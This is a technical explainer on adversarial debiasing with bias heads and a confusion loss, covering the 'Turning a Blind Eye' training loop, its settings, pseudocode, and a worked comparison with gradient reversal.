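# Adversarial debiasing with bias heads and a confusion loss

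## Spurious features and why one would remove them

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network so that its internal representation of an input holds as little information as possible about a property, such as a person's gender, that its predictions should not depend on. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker introduced the variant that uses bias heads and a confusion loss in *Turning a Blind Eye* (2018). They attached extra classifiers to a face-analysis network, one for each unwanted property, and trained the network until those classifiers could do little better than guess.

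Their first experiment used an age estimator trained on photographs of popular actors from IMDb, the online film database. Women in such pictures are younger than men on average. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports an average gap of 6.5 years across about 450,000 IMDb images, with the most common age in the twenties for women and 40 for men. US census data show no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce, so the gap is a feature of the pictures, not of the workforce. It also appears in other collections, and is about five years in UTK, which researchers built for training face algorithms.

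A network that learns age from these photographs can lower its training error by guessing a little younger for every woman and a little older for every man. Alvi and colleagues tested an ordinary age network on a set with equal numbers of women and men in each age band, and it tended to underestimate the women's ages and overestimate the men's. When they plotted the network's internal representations of the test faces in two dimensions, women and men fell into clearly separate regions, although the age training had used no gender labels.

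### The basic vocabulary

Alvi and colleagues use the term *spurious variation* for differences between inputs that are irrelevant to the task or misleading. A *bias attribute* is one such property with a definite set of values, like gender in the age example. It is spurious because its link with the label holds in the training data but not elsewhere. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the label and bias attribute as statistically dependent in training and independent at test time.

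Suppose for simplicity that faces are either young or old, and that 90 of every 100 training faces are young women or old men. A network that predicted age from gender alone would be 90% accurate on the training set and 50% accurate on a balanced test set. The other ten faces, the young men and old women, are "bias-conflicting" examples. Only these examples raise the training loss when the network relies on gender, and they may be too few to prevent the shortcut if gender is much easier to learn than the signs of age.

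In an image network of this kind, the *backbone* is the long stack of layers that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called *features*. The age network of Alvi and colleagues produced 4,096 features per face. (Other papers also use "spurious feature" more loosely, for a misleading aspect of the picture itself.) A *head* is a classifier that takes the features as input. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest case, a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the features. The *task head* predicts the label of interest, here age, and a *bias head* predicts a bias attribute from the same features.

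A head's raw output is one score per class, and *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Scores of 2 for "woman" and 0 for "man" become 0.88 and 0.12. For a labelled example, the *cross-entropy* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct class. Here it is 0.13 if the picture shows a woman and 2.13 if it shows a man. If the head had given each class a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69 in either case. The target can also be a distribution q over the classes, and the cross-entropy with the head's probabilities p is then −Σ qₖ log pₖ. The confusion loss is a cross-entropy of this kind, with equal probabilities as the target.

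*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far a distribution q is from another distribution p: D(q‖p) = Σ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ). It is zero when the two are the same, and 0.43 when q is an even split and p is the 0.88/0.12 output above. Alvi and colleagues used it, among other things, to compare a network's age predictions for women with its predictions for men.

### What removal would guarantee

The central idea is that if no classifier can predict gender from the features, the task head cannot use gender either, because the features are its only input.

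Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give the exact version in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* Write Z for the features, A for the bias attribute and R = h(Z) for the output of a head h. If Z has the same distribution for every value of A, then so does R, whatever the weights of the head, because R is computed from Z alone. For the film stars, any head, including one trained later on the same skewed photographs, would then output the same distribution of ages for women as for men.

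Much hangs on the words "no classifier", since in practice one can only try some classifiers. *Null It Out* (2020) builds this limit into its definition: features are "guarded" for an attribute, with respect to a given class of classifiers, if none in that class predicts the attribute better than always guessing the most common value. Features that are safe against every linear classifier may be wide open to a nonlinear one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, ran into this with X-ray features. They subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from a patient's sex or race, and a small nonlinear network still recovered the two attributes with scores of 0.97 and 0.91. (The score is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one;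 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

The accuracy of always guessing the most common value is also a weak baseline when one value dominates. If 90 of 100 faces are men, the features might raise the probability of "woman" from 10% to 40% for some faces. That is a good deal of information, but accuracy would not change because "man" would still be the best guess for every face. Alvi and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency in training, so that a classifier with no information about the class would output an even split rather than the majority value.

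### Removing an attribute and not using it

"Debiasing" often refers to either removing the attribute from the features or stopping the prediction from depending on it. By the argument above, removing the attribute also stops the prediction from depending on it, but a network can make predictions that don't depend on the attribute even if its features still contain it.

Suppose a backbone outputs two numbers, whose sum tracks age and whose difference tracks gender. A head that adds them estimates age without using gender information, even though another head could recover gender perfectly by subtracting them. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes, and they regard such models as potentially safe to use. They are concerned about models in which one weighting of the features solves both tasks, so that estimating the label partly involves estimating the attribute.

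The usual evidence of bias in a backbone is that an attribute can be predicted from its features. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes a typical test, in which researchers froze the backbones of networks that detect disease in X-rays, eye scans and skin photographs, then trained new heads to predict demographic attributes. The features contained significant information about age, race and sex, and the paper links that encoding to differences in how well the models work for different groups.

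How well an attribute can be predicted from a model's features seems to be a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it. Kim and colleagues measured the two separately on 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients. For each of 24 patient attributes, they tested how well a linear classifier could predict it from frozen features, and then how much worse the detection of 10 X-ray findings became after they subtracted the attribute's linear signal. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered detection performance by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop of all. The procedure measures only linear use, so it could have missed some nonlinear reliance on sex. But when they erased five of the attributes with a nonlinear method, the ranking stayed the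 same.

An older form of the distinction appears in work on lending. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a bank that could have inferred applicants' race from its data but did not do so when evaluating loans. The paper contrasts it with a bank whose decisions also show no association with race, but whose program computes a proxy for race as an intermediate step. The two banks are hard to tell apart from their decisions alone, so the paper proposes inspecting the program itself.

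The film-star network provides evidence of both kinds. The separate regions for women and men show that the features contained information about gender, but not that the age head used it. Some of the separation may predate the age training, because Alvi and colleagues started from a network already trained to recognise individual faces, a task for which gender is presumably useful. The skewed age predictions are better evidence that the age head used gender.

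Even when the goal is only to stop a classifier using a spurious feature, one reason to remove that feature from the backbone's representation is that people reuse backbones. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a network that predicts blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. It was trained with GroupDRO, which minimises the error of the worst-performing group, and its worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. When Deng and colleagues froze the backbone and trained a new head on the ordinary, skewed data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as for a network with no protection (40.0%). A separate classifier could predict gender from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy, though Deng and colleagues note that none of this proves the original head used gender. The protection GroupDRO gave the original head did not carry over to the new one, whereas successful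 removal protects every head later trained on the same features.

Removing every trace of an attribute from the features is a much stronger requirement than making the model invariant to it. Parikh and colleagues call a model invariant to an attribute if changing the attribute, with everything else held fixed, leaves the prediction unchanged. An age estimator could be invariant to gender and still predict higher ages for men on average because the men it was shown were older. If its features contain no trace of gender, the predicted ages must have the same distribution for both groups, whatever their true ages. This reduces accuracy when the attribute and the label really are correlated.

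### From naming datasets to removing attributes

The method grew out of work on dataset bias, which at first had little to do with gender or race. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) devised a game called Name That Dataset. They drew 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known collections and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added data. When they restricted the game to cropped pictures of cars from five collections, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views, and another favoured racing cars. When they trained a car classifier on one collection and tested it on the others, these differences cut the average score from 53.4% on the original collection to 27.5%.

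Networks can still identify which dataset an image came from, even when the datasets are much larger. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network on three huge sets of web images, and it named the right set 84.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. They also trained a backbone without dataset labels, froze it, and fitted a linear head to predict the dataset. The head reached 78% accuracy, so the backbone's features contained information about the images' origin even though it wasn't trained to predict it.

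It is less clear what they had picked up. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the accuracy comes from traces of each image's original resolution, which survive resizing. When they instead grouped images by content, using features designed to ignore such traces, the match with the datasets dropped to near chance. So a classifier that can tell two groups apart, including women and men, shows that their features differ but not what the difference is.

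*Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012), an early attempt to correct for dataset bias, gave each dataset its own set of bias weights, alongside a set shared by all of them. Bias heads came out of work on *domain adaptation*, the study of how to carry a classifier from one kind of data (the source domain) to another (the target domain) that has few or no labels. A standard test is to train a classifier on Amazon product photographs of office objects, then have it recognise the same kinds of objects in webcam shots.

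*Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) trained the backbone to learn features in which two domains look alike, so that a test like Name That Dataset would be harder to pass. It added a penalty to the ordinary classification loss, equal to the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the source and target images. The penalty's weight had to be chosen carefully, because too high a value would push all the features so close together that they became useless. Matching the averages also doesn't guarantee that the domains are indistinguishable. If every source image had the feature value 0 and the target images were split evenly between −1 and +1, the averages would match, but a classifier could still separate the domains perfectly.

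In 2015, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues replaced the distance with a classifier in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*. They counted features as domain-invariant if a classifier trained on them could not distinguish the two domains. They trained the backbone to push that classifier's output towards an even split, while continuing to train the classifier to tell the domains apart. The backbone's objective is the confusion loss, applied only to the distinction between source and target.

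Alvi and colleagues applied the same method to any property for which they had labels, not just the domain, and allowed several properties at once, each with its own bias head. Tzeng and colleagues wanted a classifier that would work on the target domain, whereas Alvi and colleagues wanted the age estimator to stop treating women and men differently. Domain labels need no annotation, because anyone who pools two datasets knows which image came from which, but somebody has to record gender or head pose. The 2018 method reduces this work by letting each bias attribute have its own dataset, so that no single photograph needs all the labels. Gender labels came from IMDb and head pose labels from an existing face collection. For ancestral origin, Alvi and colleagues gathered 14,000 images through a search engine and sorted them by hand into four broad groups.

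## The network, its heads and the training loop

Alvi and colleagues called their training procedure *joint learning and unlearning* (JLU). Later papers often call it TABE, after the title *Turning a Blind Eye*. The procedure alternates between training the bias heads and training the rest of the network.

### One backbone, several heads

The network was VGG-M, which has eight layers. Five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) apply small filters across the picture, and three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8) combine the results into weighted sums. The backbone is conv1 to fc7, and fc7 outputs the list of 4,096 features. JLU replaces the single final classifier with one task head and M bias heads, which all take these features as input.

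A bias head is tiny compared with the backbone. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021), which applied the method to skin-cancer images, used a single layer for each head. With 4,096 features, a single-layer gender head has 4,096 weights for "woman" and 4,096 for "man", plus a constant for each. The bias heads can be removed after training, so they don't slow down predictions.

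The heads sit near the end of the network, as in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021), which used the same kind of training loop to remove scanner information from features of brain scans. Its age-prediction network had the bias head attached to a late layer, partly because few weights came after that layer. If some scanner information survived, the rest of the network would have little capacity to relearn how to use it.

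### A dataset for each head

Each bias attribute can have its own dataset. For example, an age network that should ignore head pose can learn age from pictures of film stars and pose from a separate collection without age labels. Pictures from the pose collection contribute to the pose head's losses but never to the age loss. An alternative is to rebalance the training data so that the bias attributes no longer correlate with the label, but this requires every image to be labelled for every attribute. Alvi and colleagues considered that infeasible for most existing datasets, which were usually made with one task in mind.

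A weakness of this arrangement is that the pose head only receives features of pictures from the pose collection. Training therefore pushes the features to be uninformative about pose on those pictures, but the loss doesn't enforce this for the pictures of film stars. The effect probably carries over to them if the two collections look alike.

With separate datasets, Dinsdale and colleagues could also use scans without an age label to help remove scanner information, because the scanner is nearly always recorded. They could restrict the removal to a chosen subset of scans while training the age prediction on all of them, which matters when age and scanner are correlated.

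### The objective, and what each term may change

The full objective adds up three kinds of loss:

L = L_task + Σₘ βₘ Lₘ + α · (1/M) Σₘ Cₘ

L_task is the task head's cross-entropy, Lₘ is the bias-classification loss of bias head m, and Cₘ is the confusion loss for the same head. The numbers βₘ and α are weights that the user chooses. For one image and an attribute with K possible values, to which the head gives probabilities p₁ to p_K, the confusion loss is

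C = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

The confusion loss is lowest when a bias head gives every value of its attribute the same probability. For a gender head, the loss is 1.12 when the outputs are 0.88 and 0.12, and 0.69 when both are 0.5.

The sum is a little misleading on its own, because each term may change only some of the network's parameters:

| Term | Images it uses | Parameters it may change |
|---|---|---|
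| Task loss | Task dataset | Backbone and task head |
| Bias-classification loss of head m | Dataset for attribute m | Bias head m |
| Confusion loss of head m | Dataset for attribute m | Backbone |

Both restrictions on the bias terms are essential. If the bias-classification loss could change the backbone, it would train the backbone to make gender easier to predict. If the confusion loss could change the bias head, training could minimize that loss trivially by setting all the head's weights to zero. The head would then output an even split for every face, but the features would still contain as much gender information as before.

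Tzeng and colleagues described the two losses as standing "in direct opposition", and a short calculation shows what would happen if one ignored this and minimised their sum over all the parameters at once. Let p be the probability that a gender head gives to the correct answer, and take β = 1. The two bias terms add up to

−log p + α · [−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)]

which is smallest at p = (1 + α/2)/(1 + α). With α = 0.1, that is about 0.95. The network would settle on features from which the head can tell women from men almost perfectly, and the head would merely be a little less confident than it could be. Even with α = 1 the answer would be 0.75. So the two losses need separate steps, each with the other side's parameters held fixed.

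### One full iteration

In an age network with a single bias head for gender, each iteration starts by training the bias head. The backbone, which stays fixed, converts each face in a gender-labelled batch into 4,096 numbers. The gender head turns these into two probabilities, the cross-entropy measures how wrong they are, and a gradient step adjusts the head's weights. This repeats with new batches until the head stops improving. It is then roughly the best gender classifier of its kind for the current features, and its accuracy indicates how much gender information those features contain.

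The training loop then freezes the bias head and updates the rest of the network. A batch of faces with age labels passes through the backbone and task head to give the task loss. A batch from the gender dataset passes through the backbone and bias head to give the confusion loss, which doesn't depend on the gender labels. The gradient of the combined loss, L_task + αC, passes back through the bias head without changing it. The head's weights determine which changes to the features would bring its output closer to an even split, and the update adjusts the backbone to make those changes and improve age predictions.

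This step changes the features slightly, which leaves the gender head slightly out of date. The next iteration retrains the head on whatever gender information remains in the features.

Dinsdale and colleagues use a slightly different scheme, with three updates per batch. They update the backbone and task head on the task loss, then the bias head, and then the backbone on the confusion loss alone. They insist on updating the bias head before the confusion step because the confusion loss can only remove information that the head has learned to use. The three updates raised the training time from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds per batch. The time didn't triple because two of the updates change only part of the network. Each further bias attribute adds two more passes.

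### The settings

Alvi and colleagues froze conv1 to conv5 of their pretrained face-recognition backbone in all their experiments. Updating those layers had brought no significant improvement, and freezing them made training much faster. Freezing also leaves any gender information in the output of conv5 intact. JLU can only train fc6 and fc7 not to pass it on, so a new classifier attached to conv5 could still use it.

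Training used stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient, was 0.0001, except in the classification layers, where it was 0.001. With the higher rate, the heads could adapt to changes in the features faster than the backbone made new ones. This may not have been the original reason for the higher rate, since the task head got it too, and it is common to train new layers faster than pretrained ones.

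The weight α, set to 0.1, determines how strongly the backbone is trained to confuse the bias heads at the expense of the task. With α at zero, the backbone would train exactly like the baseline. The objective averages the confusion losses, so with three bias heads, each loss is weighted 0.033 times as much as the task loss. Tzeng and colleagues used 0.01 for a single domain classifier, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei settled on 0.03 after trying several values. Dinsdale and colleagues found their results robust to the choice of weights.

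All the βₘ were 1. No other term changes bias head m, so in plain gradient descent doubling βₘ has the same effect as doubling that head's learning rate. Alvi and colleagues suggested that different weights for different heads might help with attributes that are hard to remove. Raising βₘ would give the backbone a better-trained bias head to confuse, but it wouldn't increase the weight of the confusion loss. Dinsdale and colleagues allow both changes by giving each bias-classification loss and each confusion loss its own weight.

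The last setting, the inverse-frequency class weights, also matters for the confusion loss. Suppose that 90% of the faces in the gender dataset are men. Without weights, a head whose input features carry no information about gender should output 0.9 for "man", and the confusion loss would be 1.20 instead of its minimum of 0.69. Training would then keep changing the backbone's features to lower the loss, even though the output reveals nothing about any individual face. With the weights, the same head should output 0.5, which is the target of the confusion loss.

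Putting an equal number of images from each scanner into every batch solves the same problem. Preložnik and Špiclin (2026) did this in *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, where they trained a network to outline lesions in brain scans while removing scanner information. They report that unequal numbers impeded the unlearning.

The method does not require these particular values. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) applied the confusion loss to a different network, ResNet-18, on small pictures of objects. They trained it for 500 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.0003, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

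### The loop as pseudocode

The version below uses the 2018 settings. It adds a warm-up, which Dinsdale and colleagues recommend, and a fixed number k of head steps for each backbone step.

```
load the pretrained backbone and freeze conv1 to conv5
create the task head and bias heads 1..M

warm-up: train backbone + task head on the task loss, and
         each bias head on its own loss (backbone fixed),
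         until the task loss levels off

repeat until training ends:

    # 1. bias heads learn, backbone fixed
    repeat k times:
        for m in 1..M:
            x, a = batch from the dataset for attribute m
            z    = backbone(x), treated as a constant
            loss = beta[m] * weighted_cross_entropy(head[m](z), a)
            update head[m]                    # rate 0.001

    # 2. backbone and task head learn, bias heads fixed
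    x, y = batch from the task dataset
    loss = weighted_cross_entropy(task_head(backbone(x)), y)
    for m in 1..M:
        x = batch from the dataset for attribute m
        p = softmax(head[m](backbone(x)))
        loss = loss - (alpha / M) * mean(log(p))
    update fc6 and fc7                        # rate 0.0001
    update task_head                          # rate 0.001

discard the bias heads
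```

Here mean(log(p)) averages over both the images in the batch and the values of the attribute. In the second part, the bias heads' weights should not be updated, but the gradient still has to pass through the heads to reach the backbone. Switching off gradients for the heads altogether is an easy mistake.

### How many head steps per backbone step

The published algorithm has no k. It trains the bias heads until the gradient of their loss is zero, and only then updates the backbone. Taken literally, this would never finish, because gradients from random batches fluctuate and don't settle at exactly zero. And if the features separate women from men perfectly, the loss of a single-layer head has no minimum, since larger weights always lower it a little more. Anyone who implements JLU also has to choose how often to retrain the heads, because the paper's text describes retraining at each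 iteration, while the algorithm's outer loop runs over epochs.

The same choice comes up in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator corresponds to the bias head, and the generator to the backbone. Goodfellow and colleagues did not train the discriminator to completion before each generator step, because that would take too much computation and the discriminator would overfit a finite dataset. Instead, they alternated k discriminator steps with one generator step, and used k = 1 in their experiments because it required the least computation.

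*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) reports that later image generators used k = 2 or k = 5. It notes that a small k is justified only if each generator step is small enough to leave the best discriminator nearly unchanged. For JLU, this means that k and the backbone's learning rate should be chosen together. If the backbone changes little in each step, the best gender head also changes little, and a few head steps are enough for the head to adapt.

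A higher learning rate for the head can replace extra steps. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) analyses training with separate rates for the two networks and shows that, under certain assumptions, it converges to a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change alone. The analysis doesn't require the two losses to be opposites, which matters here because the confusion loss is not simply the bias-classification loss with its sign flipped. The result is about GANs, though, and doesn't guarantee that a particular bias head will keep up.

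Dinsdale and colleagues took one head step per batch, after a warm-up. Preložnik and Špiclin instead varied how often the confusion step happens. They tried fixed ratios from one to five task steps for each confusion step, and found that different ratios were best on different measures of segmentation quality. They then tied the schedule to the bias head's accuracy, taking a confusion step only once the accuracy had stayed above chance, plus a small tolerance, for a set number of iterations in a row. This version had the best average rank across five measures, but only narrowly (4.0, against 4.2 for the best fixed schedule they list), and it didn't come first on any single measure. Because they had six bias heads at different depths of the network, and each step changed the features, they also ran a fresh forward pass before each confusion step.

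### When a head falls behind

The confusion loss measures how well one particular head predicts the bias attribute. If that head is out of date, the loss can be at its minimum while the attribute can still be predicted from the features.

Suppose two of the features are both +1 for women and −1 for men, and the gender head uses only the first. The backbone can minimize the confusion loss by setting the first feature to 0 for everyone. The head's output becomes an even split, the confusion loss drops to 0.69 and its gradient vanishes. But the second feature still identifies every woman and every man. With more training, the head would learn to use the second feature, the confusion loss would rise again, and its gradient would train the backbone to remove that feature too. Without that training, the low confusion loss would make the debiasing appear to have succeeded.

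An untrained head also makes removal look successful from the start, because its output is close to an even split whatever the features contain. Chance-level accuracy is evidence of removal only if the head could predict the attribute before removal began. Dinsdale and colleagues therefore train the bias head during the warm-up.

*A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) explains that a slow generator gives the discriminator time to learn new patterns before those patterns are used to train the generator. A generator that is too fast keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before it has learned the old ones. In JLU, the remedies for a backbone that learns too fast for its heads are more head steps, a higher learning rate for the heads or a lower one for the backbone. Extra steps take time, though, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei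 dropped the tenfold boost to the heads' learning rate when they used several bias heads, because it seemed to make training unstable.

### A bias that is known, named and labelled

JLU removes only the biases that its bias heads have labels for. Before training starts, somebody has to suspect a bias, define it as a set of categories and label enough images. Alvi and colleagues present JLU as a method for *known* biases, and Wang and colleagues also assume that the labels are available during training. The trained network doesn't need bias labels to make a prediction.

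The work needed to label a bias attribute depends on the attribute. The scanner used for a brain scan is usually on record. For skin images, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei wanted to remove the influence of rulers and pen marks that doctors drew on the skin. They tried to detect both automatically by colour. This worked fairly well for pen marks, though they had to find the missed ones by hand. It failed for rulers, probably because hairs have similar pixel values, so they checked every image for rulers themselves. The training set had 35,574 images, but they describe the job as quick because both objects are easy to spot. They had no record of the camera used for each picture, so they used the image's dimensions as a stand-in, which they warn may not work for other collections.

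Labels also have to be accurate. The IMDb pictures come from actors' profiles and sometimes show a co-star instead, labelled with the wrong gender and age. Alvi and colleagues ran 150,000 of them through a commercial face-analysis service and kept the 60,000 for which its gender estimate matched the label and its age estimate was within ten years. A gender classifier trained and tested on the full set was 75% accurate, compared with 99% for one trained and tested on the cleaned set. Part of the gain must come from the selection, which also removed faces that are hard for any software to classify. Still, a head trained on labels as noisy as the original ones would give a poor measure of how much gender information remains.

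The categories limit what JLU can remove. A bias head needs a fixed list of values, so Alvi and colleagues divided age into bands, mostly of five years, and head pose into five directions. They chose four ancestral-origin groups that look distinct, but a head trained on those groups does not directly train the backbone to remove differences within a group. Continuous attributes are also harder to handle because ordinary cross-entropy penalises a guess of 65 for someone aged 66 as much as a guess of 20. Dinsdale and colleagues therefore spread each age label over neighbouring one-year bins in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, which gave the bias head credit for near misses. The confusion step still used an even spread over all the bins as its target.

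## The confusion loss and gradient reversal compared

In most adversarial debiasing methods, the bias head learns by minimising its cross-entropy. The methods differ in the loss that trains the backbone against the head. The confusion loss trains the backbone to make the head's output probabilities equal across the bias classes. Gradient reversal, the main alternative, trains the backbone to increase the head's error.

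*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced gradient reversal for domain adaptation. The method inserts a layer with no trainable parameters between the backbone and the classifier that predicts the domain. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, where λ is a weight the user chooses. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the layer as a "pseudo-function" R with incompatible properties, since R(z) = z but its derivative is minus the identity matrix. Because the layer reverses the gradient, a single backward pass trains the classifier to lower its cross-entropy and the backbone to raise it, so the two don't need separate steps.

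Gradient reversal is still in use. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) added a gradient reversal layer to a hate-speech classifier to suppress information about which of eight demographic groups a post targets.

Alvi and colleagues decided against gradient reversal because it "penalizes correct classifications". They wanted instead a head that was equally uninformative about every value of the attribute. This difference can be seen in the gradients of the two losses.

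### The formula and its floor

For an attribute with K possible values, the confusion loss splits into a constant and a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ = log K + D(u‖p)

Here u is the uniform distribution, which gives each value the probability 1/K. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals u, so the confusion loss reaches its minimum, log K, only when the output is exactly even. The loss grows without limit as any pₖ approaches zero.

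The floor of the confusion loss is log K for K classes, which is 0.693 for two classes and 1.386 for four. *ImUnity* (Cackowski, Barbier and colleagues, 2021) applied the loss to brain scans from 11 sites, for which the floor is 2.398. A confusion loss of 1.4 would be nearly perfect for a head with four ancestral-origin groups but poor for a gender head, so log K should be subtracted from each loss before comparing attributes.

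Cackowski and colleagues define the loss for a batch as the average of the losses for the individual images, which is different from computing the loss on the average output. If a gender head outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for half the faces and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other half, its average output is an even split, but the loss is 1.204 for every face and therefore for the batch.

Alvi and colleagues implemented the confusion loss as the divergence between the head's output p and the uniform distribution u. If they computed D(u‖p), training is the same as with the cross-entropy between u and p, because the two differ only by the constant log K, which has no gradient. The reverse divergence, D(p‖u), equals log K minus the output's entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, train the backbone on this version. It also has its minimum at an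 even split, but its gradient is different.

### The two gradients

Let s₁ to s_K be the head's raw scores, often called logits. Softmax gives log pₖ = sₖ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), so the confusion loss in terms of the scores is

C = log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − (1/K) Σₖ sₖ

The derivative of the first term with respect to sₖ is pₖ, and the derivative of the second is −1/K. The gradient at score k is therefore pₖ − 1/K.

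For ordinary cross-entropy, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the same calculation gives pₖ − yₖ. *Moment Alignment* (2025) derives the corresponding gradient for the weights of a linear classifier, (pₖ − yₖ) times the input. This gradient trains the bias head. Gradient reversal flips the sign before the gradient reaches the backbone, so with λ = 1 the backbone receives yₖ − pₖ.

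The confusion gradient is zero when the bias head's output is uniform across classes. The reversed gradient is zero when pₖ = yₖ for every class, meaning the head is correct and completely certain. Gradient reversal therefore gives the backbone the weakest signal when the bias is easiest to predict from the features.

The confusion gradient also contains no yₖ, so the backbone's update needs no bias labels. Roy and Boddeti point out the same advantage of their entropy version, which can train the backbone on images without attribute labels. In principle, an age network could apply the pose head's confusion loss to the film-star pictures as well as to the pose collection. But the pose head would have learned only from the pose collection, so its output on other kinds of pictures might be unreliable.

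### A worked example with two classes

Suppose a gender head receives the features of a woman's face, and p is the probability it gives to "woman". The table lists the gradient at the score for "woman". The gradient at the score for "man" has the same size and opposite sign. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value lowers the score for "woman", the correct answer.

| p, correct class | Confusion loss | Gradient, confusion loss | Gradient, reversal |
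|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.308 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 1.204 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.204 | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.308 | −0.49 | 0.99 |

The top row is typical of early training, when the features separate women from men and the head classifies most faces correctly and confidently. The confusion gradient is then 49 times the reversed one. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes this weakness of reversal, in which the domain classifier converges quickly at the start and the gradient for the backbone vanishes. A larger λ would help only partly, because setting it to 49 to match the confusion gradient at p = 0.99 would also raise the reversed gradient at an even split to 24.5.

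In the middle row, the confusion loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The reversed gradient still has a size of 0.5 and moves the output towards "man". It grows as the head becomes more wrong. With the head held fixed, gradient reversal has no minimum, since the cross-entropy can rise without limit.

A confidently wrong gender head shows that gender information remains, because confident errors require features that differ between the classes. If the head is wrong about 90% of faces, swapping its two outputs makes it right about 90%. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018) raise this objection to gradient reversal in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*. Once the backbone stops changing, the classifier can recover by reversing its answers. Accuracy well below chance during training is therefore a warning that the backbone still encodes gender.

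The gradient of 0.5 at an even split is less harmful than it looks in the table, because it applies to a single face. If a woman and a man have identical features, their reversed gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel in a batch with equal numbers of women and men. Gradient reversal can therefore also stop changing the features once they contain no gender information, but only on average. A batch with 20 women and 12 men would still produce an update under gradient reversal, but not under the confusion loss.

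Roy and Boddeti compared how the two kinds of training behave near such a resting point. In their example, the backbone, task head and bias head each had a single weight, and the input was the same for every combination of labels. There was nothing to learn, so all three weights should have gone to zero. With the task head's weight held at zero, gradient reversal made the other two weights circle the resting point without converging, while the entropy version converged. This was a very small linear model with simultaneous updates, and both methods converged when Roy and Boddeti used a quadratic head instead.

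### More than two classes

With three or more classes, gradient reversal has a further problem, because the cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. Roy and Boddeti compare the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) when the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is about 1.1 for both, although the first output is more informative. The confusion loss is 1.19 for the first and 1.10, its minimum, for the second.

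The gradients differ even more. For the output (0.33, 0.17, 0.5), where the first class is correct, the reversed gradient is (0.67, −0.17, −0.50). A training step lowers the first score and raises the other two, and it raises the third most, even though that class was already the most likely. The confusion gradient is roughly (0, −0.16, 0.17), so a step leaves the first score almost unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

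### How the gradient reaches the features

A linear head computes its scores as sₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ, where z is the feature vector, wₖ is the weight vector for class k and bₖ is a constant. The gradient of the confusion loss at the features is then

Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K) wₖ

The coefficients pₖ − 1/K add up to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every wₖ leaves the sum unchanged, and only the differences between the weight vectors matter. For two classes, the gradient of the confusion loss is (p₁ − ½)(w₁ − w₂), and the gradient from reversal is (y₁ − p₁)(w₁ − w₂). Both are multiples of w₁ − w₂, so the choice of loss only determines which way each face's features should move along that direction and how strongly.

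The gradient from a gender head on 4,096 features is therefore limited to one direction in that feature space. Gender information in any other direction produces no gradient until the head's weights change. A head with five pose classes can supply at most four independent directions.

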